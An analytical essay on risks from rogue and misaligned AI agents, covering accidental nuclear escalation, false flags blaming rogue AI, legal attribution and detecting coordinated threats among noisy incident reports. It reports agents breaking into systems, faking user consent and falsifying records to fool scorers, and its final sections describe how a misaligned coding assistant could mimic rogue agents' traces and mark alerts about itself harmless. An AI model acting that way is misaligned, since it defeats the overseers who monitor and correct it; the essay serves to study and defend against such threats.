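Johnson (2021), in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, argues that digital technology has made it more plausible that a third party could provoke a nuclear war between two states, because the third party no longer needs a nuclear weapon of its own. A shorter version, the Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, describes a cyberattack on two rivals that convinces each that the other is responsible. It also cites a false 2016 news story that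 Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defence minister believed the story and replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear power too.

Johnson's third parties mostly want to cause trouble. A rogue agent might set off a war without that aim, which makes it more like the accidents that the economist Thomas Schelling considered in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960). "Accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war," he wrote. In his account, a false alarm is dangerous mainly when leaders believe that whoever strikes first will gain a great advantage. Leaders who lose nothing by waiting an hour can wait for better evidence, but those who might lose their weapons by waiting may attack out of fear, knowing that the other side is making the same calculation.

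A rogue agent could cause such an alarm because many countries' nuclear and conventional forces share equipment, including satellites, communication links and command posts. Specialists call this entanglement. For example, two nuclear powers might be in a crisis, with their forces on alert, when an agent looking for computing power uses a contractor's stolen password to enter a military network. The agent does not know that the network also carries warnings from satellites that detect missile launches. It shuts down some programs to make room for a copy of itself, and the warnings stop.

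The officers on duty now see an intruder in their network and a gap in their view of the enemy's missiles, which is roughly what they would expect just before a first strike. A Russian missile takes about 25 minutes to reach the United States, and one fired between neighbouring countries would take much less. That is too little time for anyone to study the intruder's code and establish who sent it.

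Researchers have described similar accidents with other causes. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) considers autonomous weapons that hit part of a regional command system and unintentionally damage the nuclear command system connected to it. The political scientist Jon Lindsay points out that even skilled human hackers make mistakes in complicated systems and might start a nuclear war by accident. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* finds that entanglement and complex networks raise the risk of accidental nuclear use. It rates attacks that exploit leaders' trust in their data as carrying the greatest risk of escalation.

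A rogue agent would be more likely than a major power's hackers to break into systems connected to nuclear forces by mistake. Countries such as the United States and China have intelligence services that can find out which systems these are, and they have good reasons to leave them alone. An agent trying only to get processors or passwords might not know which systems are connected to nuclear forces, or have any reason to avoid them.

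Still, several things have to go wrong at once. The agent has to get into a sensitive military network and disrupt the right part of it during a crisis, and leaders have to assume the worst. US commanders have described the cyber threat to their current nuclear command systems as fairly small, partly because the equipment is old and has few outside connections, though modernisation is likely to add more.

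### Why cyberattacks have rarely escalated

The best reason to doubt this path to war is that states have tolerated very costly cyberattacks without going to war over them. The main example is NotPetya, a destructive program that Russian military intelligence released against Ukraine in June 2017. It spread on its own far beyond Ukraine and cost companies around the world billions of dollars. Several victims were in NATO countries, but no government treated the attack as a cause for war. The United States and Britain did not publicly blame Russia until February 2018, and the American response included sanctions but no military action.

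Like a rogue population, NotPetya spread out of control and did damage that its makers may not have intended. Governments were confident that Russia had carried it out, which should have made war more likely than after an attack by a rogue population, but they did not go to war. They therefore seem unlikely to fight over an attack whose source they cannot establish. The great majority of what a rogue population did would probably end in the same way, with repairs, accusations and perhaps sanctions.

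But governments had almost eight months between the attack and the public accusation. NotPetya mostly disrupted businesses, and no minister thought that waiting a day would leave the country unable to defend itself. Restraint is much easier under those conditions than when a missile-warning system fails during a crisis. Past cyberattacks provide little evidence of how governments would act in that case, because no publicly known attack has created it.

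There are also signs that restraint has limits. In 2019 Israel bombed a building that it said housed Hamas hackers. According to Baliga and colleagues, this was apparently the first time a state had answered a cyber threat with immediate military force, though the bombing took place during several days of fighting in Gaza, so the hacking did not start the conflict. In 2018 the United States declared it might answer a cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Some of the channels that would let rivals clear up a mistake have also deteriorated. The United States and Russia extended their crisis hotline to cyber incidents in 2013, but in November 2024 the Kremlin said the line was not in use.

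A rogue population would therefore add little to the chance that an ordinary cyberattack leads to war. It could add more when an intrusion affects military systems during a crisis and leaders have only minutes to respond, though nobody knows how much. The added probability may be very small, but the result could be a nuclear war, so the expected harm could still be large.

The danger would also differ between countries. Schelling's remedy was to build forces that could survive a surprise attack, so that leaders could safely wait. The United States and Russia have missile submarines at sea, which give them some of that security. Johnson is more worried about states with weaker nuclear command systems, such as India, Pakistan and North Korea.

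If leaders already knew that a rogue population existed, they would know that rogue AIs, rather than another state, might be responsible for the intrusion, and that could persuade them to wait. But a hostile government would blame rogue AIs whether or not they were responsible. The back channel that RAND's players wanted would be most useful if the two governments had already exchanged samples of known rogue agents and agreed on how to recognise them.

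## The 2018 Winter Olympics cyberattack: rogue AI as a cover for states and criminals

American officials suspected Iraq in 1998 without anyone trying to mislead them. Attackers can also mislead investigators on purpose by making an operation look like someone else's work, which is called a false flag. The hackers who attacked the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, used an elaborate false flag to try to make North Korea look responsible. Their malware struck during the opening ceremony on 9 February 2018. If a rogue AI population existed, attackers could try to make an attack look like its work instead, and the Olympic case gives some idea of how well that might succeed.

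### What Olympic Destroyer disrupted

The attackers began preparing at least seven weeks before the ceremony. Their phishing campaign, which used deceptive messages to get into officials' computers, began on 22 December 2017, according to SiliconANGLE's *US intelligence officials point finger at Russia over Olympic hacking* (2018). On the night of the ceremony, the malware, which researchers named Olympic Destroyer, deleted files that the Games' computers needed to run. The website, display screens and public Wi-Fi crashed, according to *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*, an entry in a legal reference work from CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated research centre. Many people could not print their tickets, and their seats stayed empty.

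Engineers tried to rebuild the servers, but something still in the network kept disabling them, as Longreads' *Olympic Destroyer* (2019) recounts. Even so, they had the systems working again within several hours. The malware had also reached two resort hotels, a ski-resort software company and the IT supplier Atos, according to Dark Reading's *Olympic Destroyer's 'False Flag' Changes the Game*.

### The forged header

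Within days, researchers found features in the code that they recognized from the work of Chinese, Russian and North Korean hackers. The most striking resemblance was to the work of Lazarus, a North Korean group. Olympic Destroyer contained a wiper, a smaller program that overwrote files with zeroes in almost the same way as a Lazarus wiper.

Analysts at the security company Kaspersky considered the similar code weak evidence of the connection, according to the company's research blog, Securelist. On 13 February they found what looked like much stronger evidence in the wiper's Rich header, a hidden record that Microsoft's programming tools add to most programs they build. The record lists the tools used and their versions. The wiper's header was identical to one in a Lazarus file, which suggested that the same people had built both.

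But somebody had copied the header from a Lazarus file, and it did not match the wiper. The header described a program built with Visual Studio 6, a Microsoft toolset from the 1990s, while the wiper had start-up code that only the 2010 version produces. The wiper also referred to a Windows file that did not exist when Visual Studio 6 was current. A nearly identical program built with the 2010 tools had a completely different header.

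The analysts also found another copy of the wiper, which someone in France had uploaded to a malware-scanning service on the day of the attack. Its timestamp suggested that the attackers had built it less than two hours after striking the hotels. They had removed a 60-minute delay, probably because they were in a hurry. This copy also had a genuine header, which they had apparently forgotten to fake.

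The forgery did not fool Kaspersky's analysts for long. They thought the match "too good to be true" and held back from naming Lazarus. On 14 February another security company, Recorded Future, suggested a false flag in *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018), because the code resembled the work of too many different groups. Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* (2018) announced proof of the forgery on 8 March.

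### From the forgery to the indictment

The forged header gave investigators reason to doubt that North Korea was responsible, but they needed other evidence to identify who had forged it.

By the closing weekend, unnamed American officials were blaming the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. The South China Morning Post's *Russia ‘hacked the Olympics’* (2018) cites an intelligence report that the GRU had access to as many as 300 Olympic computers in early February. The officials also said the GRU had used North Korean internet addresses as a disguise. Outside experts could not yet tell whether this access had caused the disruption at the opening ceremony.

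Private researchers investigated the attack using public evidence. One of them, Matonis of FireEye, looked up which sites had been hosted at each internet address the attackers had used to control their phishing campaign. The trail led to a hacking operation against the 2016 US election, according to a Wired article quoted in Slashdot's *How the 2018 Olympic Cyberattack Was Traced To Russian Hackers*.

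On 15 October 2020 a grand jury in Pittsburgh charged six officers of GRU Unit 74455, the unit accused of releasing NotPetya. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment of Destructive Malware* (2020) alleges that two of them wrote parts of Olympic Destroyer and three worked on phishing aimed at the Games. The alleged motive was revenge, because Russian athletes could not compete under their own flag after a state-sponsored doping scandal. Four days after the charges, the UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) also blamed the unit, with a certainty of at least 95%.

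| Step | Date | Time since the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Malware disrupts the opening ceremony | 9 February 2018 | |
| Kaspersky finds the matching header | 13 February 2018 | 4 days |
| Recorded Future suggests a false flag | 14 February 2018 | 5 days |
| Unnamed US officials blame the GRU | By 25 February 2018 | About 2 weeks |
| Kaspersky announces proof of the forgery | 8 March 2018 | 27 days |
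| A US grand jury charges six officers | 15 October 2020 | 2 years 8 months |

Analysts discredited the false header within a month, so it can't explain most of the delay before the charges, though even a month would be far too long in a military crisis.

### Framing a country and blaming a rogue AI

North Korea was an awkward country to frame for the attack. It had sent a team to the Games, so it had no obvious reason to sabotage them, and its government could deny the charge. Analysts could also compare the forgery with plenty of earlier malware from Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group.

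A rogue AI has no government to issue a denial, and it doesn't need a motive that makes sense to anyone. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were largely trying to find out how a scorer worked, so an odd choice of target no longer rules out a rogue agent.

Someone who frames another country may hope that the victim will retaliate against it, while someone who blames a rogue AI usually wants the victim to repair its computers and retaliate against nobody. Blaming an AI could therefore make any single attack less likely to lead to war. Even a government that doubted the story might accept it in public to avoid a fight. But attackers who expected to escape punishment would probably attack more often, as in the deterrence model of Baliga and colleagues, and some of the attacks might do more damage than the attacker planned.

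The deception would also be easier to carry out. The GRU had to make Russian malware look North Korean. An attacker posing as a rogue AI could use a real AI agent, built from an open-weight model and a free harness, so most of the evidence would be genuine. The agent really would write its own tools, work through the night and make thousands of failed attempts. The attacker would mainly have to hide that a person had given the agent instructions.

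People would more readily believe that rogue AI was responsible if they already knew of a rogue population, as in the power company example with its invented probabilities. But investigators could also compare the attack with what they knew about that population. If they had captured real rogue agents, they would know which models the agents used and how they spread. An impostor could copy a captured agent, much as the GRU copied a header, and might make the same kind of mistake.

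### What could expose the deception

An attacker posing as rogue AI would find it hard to disguise its choice of targets. Olympic Destroyer's victims had little in common except the Games. A rogue population looking for processors and passwords would probably break into many places that no government cares about, so investigators could check whether the same agents had appeared elsewhere. The attacker could add some random victims as camouflage, but each extra break-in would leave more evidence and give another victim a reason to investigate.

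Investigators can also ask who benefits from an attack. A rogue agent might steal a ministry's personnel files for the passwords in them. But if a foreign government later arrests informants named in those files, the arrests suggest that the government may have been behind the theft.

Criminals who blame their thefts on a rogue population could also be exposed by how they spend the money. A rogue population might steal cryptocurrency to rent servers, so a theft alone is little evidence of who did it. But the population would probably spend most of its money on computing, whereas a criminal will eventually want to buy other things. Many cryptocurrencies have public ledgers, so investigators can follow the money to an exchange where someone may have to show identification. A patient thief, however, could spend some of the money on servers to support the cover story and leave the rest untouched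 for years.

The people involved could also expose a state or criminal group that blames its attack on rogue AI. Somebody has to choose the targets, write the instructions and collect the results, and colleagues may know about it. The American indictment attributed separate tasks to named officers, which investigators could hardly have worked out from the malware alone. A rogue population has no such people, so a single credible informant could show that the story is false.

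A true claim that an agent escaped should also be easier to support than a false one. OpenAI could back up its admission with its agents' transcripts. Other governments could ask for similar records from a state that said its own agent had escaped. But an intelligence agency would probably refuse even if the claim were true, because its agents' records would contain other secrets.

### Would "our agent escaped" be an excuse?

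International lawyers distinguish the technical work of tracing an attack from legal attribution, which determines whether the attack counts as a state's own act. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025) explains the rules, which come from articles drafted by a United Nations commission. A state is responsible for its own organs, such as armies and intelligence agencies, and for private bodies that use government powers under domestic law. It is also responsible for people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice's test for this, "effective control", is demanding, and a government that merely tolerates a group of hackers may not meet it.

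A state is still responsible when its officials disobey orders. Chen and colleagues give the example of a military officer who uses official computers to shut down another country's power grid without permission. Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, argues that a state is likewise responsible for the reasonably foreseeable results of the AI systems it deploys. He compares these systems to Stuxnet, malware that was reportedly designed for particular industrial control systems but spread well beyond them. After the break-outs of 2026, a government would find it hard to argue that an escape was unforeseeable. The UN articles excuse a state for events beyond its control unless it helped cause the situation or had accepted the risk.

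The excuse might work better against the most serious charge, a breach of the UN Charter's ban on the use of force. Buchan (2026) reports in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force* that most legal commentators think a state breaches the ban only if it intends to use force. On the most common version of this view, the state must intend to use force against the country it hits. A state that sent an AI agent to spy would therefore not breach the ban if the agent wiped critical data by mistake.

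Buchan disagrees that an unlawful use of force requires intent. Other scholars point out that when the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 because of an outdated map, China did not specifically accuse it of an unlawful use of force. Buchan replies that China called the bombing an attack and a violation of international law "[w]hether deliberate or not", and that Russia and Iraq said it violated the UN Charter. He also finds that none of the recent government statements on cyber operations requires intent. Even if the other scholars are right, a state that lost control of its AI agent could still have violated the victim's sovereignty, which is a lesser charge.

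### Attacks from someone else's territory

A state might instead say that the agents were never its own and had only used computers in its territory. In a worked example, the Cyber Policy Portal concludes that a state is not responsible for an attack that someone else launched through its infrastructure without its knowledge.

The state may still have to do something about the attack. According to Just Security, international law arguably requires states to take care over AI agents that people develop or deploy in their territory, and to try to prevent or limit the harm those agents do abroad, including harm from malfunctions. CCDCOE's *Scenario 06* considers whether a state that ignores a victim's request for help has breached such a duty.

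If a state falsely blamed rogue AI and then helped the investigators, they might find its own officers behind the agents. If it refused to help, it would look guilty and might be breaking the law.

The victim has legal difficulties too. A state may take countermeasures against another state that has wronged it. These are otherwise unlawful acts, such as disabling the servers behind an attack. In CCDCOE's *Scenario 21*, one state attacks a second state's power grid and plants clues that implicate a third. The second state takes countermeasures against the third and is legally responsible for them, even though its mistake was honest. The first state is responsible for its attack, but deceiving the victim breaks no further rule.

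International courts tend to require "clear and convincing evidence" for countermeasures, so the deceiver only has to make a rogue AI's responsibility plausible enough that the victim cannot prove its case against a state. The victim could still respond in unfriendly but lawful ways that do not require the same proof, such as expelling diplomats.

### The criminal's version

Criminals who blamed a rogue AI would need that excuse to work in national courts. American hacking law applies only to people who gain access intentionally, and *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* argues that this left nobody to charge over the July attack. Gabriel Weil, a law professor quoted in eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, says that OpenAI would have been liable if one of its employees had broken into Hugging Face, but that the law currently treats an agent's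 break-in very differently.

TechRadar's *When AI agents go rogue, the law doesn’t disappear* argues the opposite, that an organisation cannot escape responsibility by saying its AI acted independently. The disagreement matters most for careless companies. A thief who claimed that an agent had acted on its own would have to explain why they kept the money, and also explain the agent's instructions if the police found them. But the excuse might work for someone who deliberately set up an agent badly and waited to see what it would steal.

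### Two attacks that used AI

Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* describes a spying campaign that Anthropic made public in November 2025. A China-linked group used Claude agents to do an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work against about 30 targets. The group would have had trouble blaming a rogue AI, because Claude ran on Anthropic's servers and the company could examine the accounts that were giving it instructions.

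The attack on Taiwan's government in July 2026 is a closer test. According to Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, it lasted from 1 to 4 July, and AI agents compromised 85 accounts and copied more than 2,564 personnel records. The agents also scanned the nuclear safety agency for weaknesses. The attackers used freely available harnesses, so they could not be identified from the software. But Al-Monitor's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month AI driven hacking campaign* (2026) reports that the Israeli company Dream recovered the agents' "complete operational workspace" and used it to reconstruct the campaign.

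Taiwan's digital ministry said the attack came from overseas and combined AI agents with manual work, according to a wire story carried by WDEZ. The manual work is direct evidence that people were involved. The targets also suited a hostile government, and outside analysts suspected a link to China.

The public evidence is thin, however. Dream declined to share its data with Reuters. The ministry said it had determined the attack's source but did not disclose it, according to Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites*. Taiwan began issuing alerts on 20 July and confirmed the attack publicly on 13 August, almost six weeks after it ended. If a rogue population had been active at the time, an accused government could have blamed it, and outsiders would have had little evidence to judge the claim.

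### When the cover is no use

Many states want their victims to know who attacked them. A government that cuts off a rival's electricity to force a concession has to make clear what it wants and that it can do it again. If the rival believes a rogue AI caused the blackout, it has no reason to concede anything. Taiwan's National Security Bureau has said that some of the cyberattacks on the island coincided with military drills. Attacks timed like this would lose much of their effect if people took them for accidents.

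A state might prefer something in between, in which the victim's leaders are fairly sure who is responsible but cannot prove it. Blaming a rogue AI would suit that purpose quite well. It would be most useful for spying, theft and sabotage, since the attacker can benefit from these without being identified.

The other limit is secret intelligence. Planted clues are meant to mislead people who examine the computers afterwards, and they may not mislead an agency that was already watching the attacker. The report about the GRU's access to Olympic computers came from secret intelligence, and officials were blaming Russia before Kaspersky published its proof. A government with similar access could learn that a supposed rogue agent had been taking orders.

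A government that identified the real attacker through secret intelligence might have trouble convincing anyone else. To prove its case, it might have to reveal an informant or a hacked network, and it would probably lose that source. If it kept the source secret, allies would have to take its word over a rogue AI story that fits the public evidence. Smaller countries without such sources would be easier to deceive, and so would private companies, which usually have only the forensic evidence.

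## The Loss of Control Observatory: finding a coordinated threat among many minor incidents

The organisers of the 2018 Winter Olympics knew the same evening that something had gone badly wrong, but a covert takeover by misaligned deployed systems would probably not be noticed so quickly. It might begin as a few small faults in different companies and ministries, and someone would have to realise that they were connected while there was still time to act. Intelligence analysts call this strategic warning. A rogue AI population could make it harder just by causing many other small faults unrelated to the takeover.

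Small AI faults are already common. The Loss of Control Observatory keeps one of the few running counts of them. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, set up the observatory in February 2026 with funding from the UK's AI Security Institute.

### What the Observatory counts

*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes how the Observatory finds posts on X in which people show an AI system acting against their wishes. Software first selects posts that mention AI together with words suggesting deceit or alarm, and that include an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap language model, told to keep anything doubtful, then discards the clearly irrelevant ones. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, scores the rest out of 9 for evidence of scheming, which the researchers define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. A score of 5 requires clear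 evidence, such as a screenshot, of behaviour that looks misaligned or covert and has no ordinary explanation that is more plausible. Finally, the researchers merge reports of the same event and remove any that came from experiments.

This is how many posts survived each step between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that passed the first screening | 183,420 |
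| Posts that scored 5 or more | 895 |
| Separate incidents | 698 |

Almost three-quarters of the incidents scored 5, and none scored 9. The only incident to score 8 involved an agent that had offered a code change to matplotlib, a widely used software library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a blog post shaming him. Later examples include an agent that inserted a fake message of consent from its user, and another that imitated its user's writing style to fake an order to delete a folder of source code.

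The count rose from 65 incidents in the first month to 319 in the last. Posts that passed the first screening rose by a factor of only 1.7 over the same period, so more talk about scheming can't easily explain the whole increase. The monthly count then fell to 158 in June and rose to 306 in July, according to IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the Centre's August figures. June's rate of about five a day was half the March peak. In the 30 days to 7 August the rate reached a new high of 11.3 a day, and by 9 August the Observatory had identified 1,664 incidents. The Centre said most had not caused major harm.

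InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026) points out that these figures also depend on how many people use AI tools and how willing they are to post about problems. News of the Hugging Face attack broke in mid-July and may have made people more willing to report their own agents. The count also doesn't measure how often agents misbehave per hour of use, which could have fallen while the total rose.

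Other trackers have very different totals because they use different rules for what to include. The AI Incident Database (2026) added 148 entries in May, June and July, covering every kind of AI harm from fraud to unfair pricing. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists only 44 cases. In all of them an agent clearly acted against its user's intention, and 25 combined overreach with deception.

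### What its method misses

The Observatory counts an incident only if a user notices it and posts a screenshot or shared chat on X. If a misaligned deployed system hid its actions well, its users would have nothing to post. A company that caught such a system might not disclose it. Agents in a rogue AI population have no users at all, so the Observatory would learn of them only through their victims, who might not know that an AI was involved.

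The rule against including experiments creates another gap. On a strict reading, it would exclude the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI was testing them at the time. The rule makes sense for a project that studies everyday use, but some of the most serious incidents of 2026 began in tests.

The Observatory can also count incidents that did not happen, because people fake screenshots, exaggerate, and mistake ordinary errors for deceit. The researchers told the scoring model to choose the lower score when in doubt and to "default to mundane error". This removes many false reports, but it also removes some true ones, especially when a system's deceit looks like a mistake.

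### Twelve traces of a system out of control

*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) considers what else an outside monitor could look for. It came out on 23 June, less than three weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, and draws on 14 interviews with specialists in fields such as cybersecurity, AI safety and open-source investigation. It covers two threats. One is an agent that escapes and acquires resources by itself. The other is an agent that an institution legitimately deployed but that exceeds its intended limits, much like a misaligned deployed system.

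The study lists 12 observable traces and rates each for how feasible it is to monitor and how valuable it would be for detection. Five rate as highly valuable and one as having low value:

| Trace | Feasibility | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Users' transcripts of disobedient or manipulative AI behaviour | High | High |
| Work far more thorough than the task needs, or great skill applied to a trivial goal | High | High |
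| Network traffic to companies that run large models | Medium | High |
| Plausible explanations that conceal what a system is doing | Medium | High |
| Unexpected outside connections, or copying across machines | Low (high with regulatory access) | High |
| Continuous activity at a pace no human could match | Medium | Low |

The other six, which include company purchasing records and passwords exposed in public code, have medium value.

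The study rates continuous activity as weak evidence because others can easily imitate it. Authorised agents also work without a break, so continuous activity is little help in telling whether anyone is in control. The mismatch between skill and goal looks more useful after the July attack, in which agents as skilled as capable hackers were trying to find out how a scorer worked. But Hugging Face learned their goal only afterwards, and a monitor has to know an agent's goal to see that it is trivial.

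Copying across machines is the most characteristic sign of a rogue population, but it is also the hardest to see without a regulator's powers. The interviewees had most confidence in watching traffic to the companies that run large models, because advanced agents have to send their requests there. Watching that traffic would miss agents running an open-weight model on hijacked computers. Bollinger and colleagues accept that outsiders can see less as agents move to local hardware, and that public sources alone cannot detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence.

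### Signals and noise at Pearl Harbor

Even a monitor with good sources can miss a threat among everything else it collects. Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the classic account of this problem, examines why Japan's attack on 7 December 1941 surprised the United States. She uses "signal" for a clue that points to a particular danger and "noise" for the irrelevant or contradictory clues around it.

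American codebreakers could read many of Japan's diplomatic messages. In September, they intercepted one in which Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into areas and report which ships were in each. This looked like an obvious warning after the attack, but Tokyo had also been asking consulates in other ports about ships, and most of the evidence had suggested that Japan would strike in South-East Asia. Wohlstetter concluded that American officials had plenty of relevant information but missed it among all the irrelevant information.

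Noise also affected how officers treated alarms. About an hour before the first bombs fell, the crew of the destroyer *Ward* reported attacking a submarine near the harbour entrance. Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, had received so many false submarine reports that he waited for confirmation.

In *The Intelligence Failure of Pearl Harbor* (1991), the historian David Kahn disagreed with Wohlstetter's conclusion. He argued that the intercepted messages contained nothing about an attack on Pearl Harbor, so analysts needed better sources, not better sorting. Both problems could affect a search for misaligned systems, but a rogue population would mainly worsen the one Wohlstetter described, because extra noise makes no difference if a misaligned system leaves no trace that anyone collects.

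### How people respond to false alarms

Hospital patient monitors show how frequent false alarms can be. Drew and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm in five intensive care units for 31 days. The monitors produced an average of 187 audible alarms per bed per day. The researchers reviewed 12,671 alarms that signaled abnormal heart rhythms and found that about 89% were false.

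Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses at a children's hospital to see whether such alarms changed their behaviour. On the ordinary ward, 99% of the alarms about patients' condition required no action. Nurses responded more slowly when they had been exposed to more of these alarms in the previous two hours. The alarms may not have caused the delay, since the nurses may have been busier at those times.

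An earlier laboratory experiment controlled for that. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave people a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About nine in ten participants responded to alarms at roughly the rate the alarms were true, so those whose alarms were usually false ignored most of them, including true ones.

Computer security teams have the same trouble. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) surveyed and interviewed security analysts, who said many of their alarms were technically correct but had a harmless explanation, such as a colleague's unusual but legitimate work. An analyst who has found a harmless explanation a hundred times will tend to expect one the next time. In 2013, security software at the American retailer Target detected the malware that thieves were using to steal 40 million payment card numbers,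 but staff saw the alerts and decided they did not need immediate follow-up.

Analysts can avoid gradually lowering their standards as they tire by deciding in advance what each kind of evidence means. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* sets out a scale of warning levels for this purpose. At Level 1, signs of trouble appear only in research. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same problem. In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, the Institute placed the break-outs of summer 2026 at Level 2. But a rogue population would permanently keep such a scale at Level 2 or above, and people would probably stop paying attention to it.

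### How more incidents weaken a detector

False alarms become a bigger problem as harmless incidents multiply, even if the detector is just as accurate as before. This is an effect of the base rate, the share of incidents that are real threats, which serves as the prior in Bayes' rule. Let N be the number of incidents, T the number of real threats among them, c the share of threats that a detector catches, and f the share of other incidents that it flags by mistake. Then

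share of flags that are real = cT / (cT + f(N − T))

Suppose there are five coordinated threats. The detector catches 90% of threats and wrongly flags 5% of other incidents. These numbers are invented. The table compares a quiet world of 200 incidents with a noisy one of 10,000.

| | 200 incidents | 10,000 incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Real threats flagged, on average | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Other incidents flagged, on average | 9.75 | 499.75 |
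| Share of flags that are real | 32% | 0.9% |

In the quiet world about one flag in three is real, and in the noisy world fewer than one in a hundred.

If analysts have time to investigate 50 flags, they can check all of them in the quiet world and will almost certainly find at least one threat. In the noisy world they would have to choose 50 out of about 504, and a random selection would have only about a 37% chance of including any real threat. Research on false alarms also gives reason to doubt that they would recognise a threat when they saw one.

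Finding one of the five could be enough to find the rest, because coordinated systems may share passwords, targets or messages. But an analyst who expects the flag to be false might close the case before looking for the others.

A detector has to be very accurate when few of the posts it scans are relevant, as the Observatory's own figures show. Its scoring model selected 895 of 183,420 posts, or about one in 205. If the model had wrongly selected one in 400 of the irrelevant posts, about half of those 895 would be irrelevant. Shaffer Shane and colleagues tested the model on 52 posts and found that it agreed with their human reviewers slightly better than the reviewers agreed with each other. That is encouraging, but 52 posts are too few to reveal an error rate of one in 400.

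Automatic detectors can fail in less predictable ways too. *Scheming evals mislead in both directions* describes a project in which two common methods of detecting scheming both failed. One produced dramatic evidence of scheming that did not exist, while the other detected nothing when a model openly responded to a harmful situation. The researchers found both errors only by reading the transcripts by hand, which becomes impractical as incidents multiply.

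### From May to September 2026

In 2026, agents coordinated on public websites for months before anyone reported it. In early September, Reuters published findings by the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers. They had found that thousands of agents used an abandoned German wiki as a message board to trade answers to a timed test. OpenAI later acknowledged the incident. According to *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026), the researchers believed these were different agents from the ones that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI had allowed the agents on the wiki to use the web.

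Other people then found more sites. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* describes how the German researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller gave the published data to his own AI agent and told it to search for the odd names and repeated phrases that the agents had used. He was sharing new sites within hours of the Reuters report. One site that volunteers found was a high school teacher's chemistry wiki, where agents had made close to 30 edits between May and July.

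Different people held different parts of the story:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| May to July | Agents leave messages on the chemistry wiki | Anyone could read them, but outsiders did not report them until September |
| 27 June | OpenAI's staff link suspicious network scanning to a hacking test | OpenAI, which let the test continue |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which did not know whose agents they were |
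| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | The public |
| 26 August | Independent investigators report that about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's tests had exchanged messages | The public |
| Early September | Reuters reports on the German wiki | The public |
| By 9 September | Researchers report at least 12 more websites | The public, though much of the evidence lacked independent confirmation |

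So about four months passed between the earliest of these edits and the first public report of such activity. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the report on the wiki, told Axios that OpenAI should have disclosed the incident immediately. Neither Axios nor Nolan establishes when OpenAI learned of it, so the table cannot show how much of the delay the company was responsible for.

This is only weak evidence that noise keeps people from noticing warnings. Nobody outside seems to have been looking at the abandoned German wiki or the chemistry class's pages where the messages appeared, and the Observatory, which searches X, would not have found them there. The messages were not lost among similar reports, so the case is closer to Kahn's explanation of Pearl Harbor than to Wohlstetter's. The agents were also trading test answers, so they were coordinated but hardly attempting a takeover.

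The events of 27 June fit Wohlstetter's account better. OpenAI's staff had a real signal, but they also had a true and seemingly harmless explanation for it. A rogue population would give security teams everywhere a similar explanation, since they could attribute almost any odd behaviour on their networks to a stray agent.

### Noise that a misaligned system can exploit

The noise described so far is incidental. Rogue agents looking for processors would waste analysts' time even if they had no connection to a planned takeover. A misaligned deployed system could also exploit the noise deliberately.

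In the earlier example, a bank's coding assistant is secretly weakening the bank's monitoring. If rogue agents often steal passwords and delete logs, the assistant could do the same and leave traces that resemble theirs. It could wait for a week when rogue agents were unusually active and the security team was behind on its work. If the bank also used the assistant to sort security alerts, it could mark alerts about its own actions as harmless. It could do all this without any cooperation from the rogue agents.

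Incidental noise raises the number of incidents but doesn't make a real threat look different. Exploited noise also lowers the share of threats the detector catches. If that share fell from 90% to 30% in the noisy world, analysts checking 50 flags would have about a 14% chance of seeing at least one of the five threats, down from 37%.

Japan did something similar in 1941, when its radio operators sent false messages suggesting that its aircraft carriers were still in home waters. AI agents have already falsified records, both in OpenAI's tests and in the incidents the Observatory collects, mostly in crude attempts to fool a scorer or get round an approval rule. The evidence does not show an AI system timing its actions to coincide with other agents' misbehaviour, and a system would need to know a good deal about its monitors to do that well.

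The distinction also affects how defenders should respond. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidental losses of control and progressively stronger measures for adversarial ones. A circuit breaker suits a stray agent, because stopping the agent ends the problem. But if the bank's security software traced a deleted log to the assistant and only restarted the assistant, the bank might close the case while other copies continued elsewhere. Staff would need to investigate what the deletion had helped to hide, which they could not do for every minor incident.

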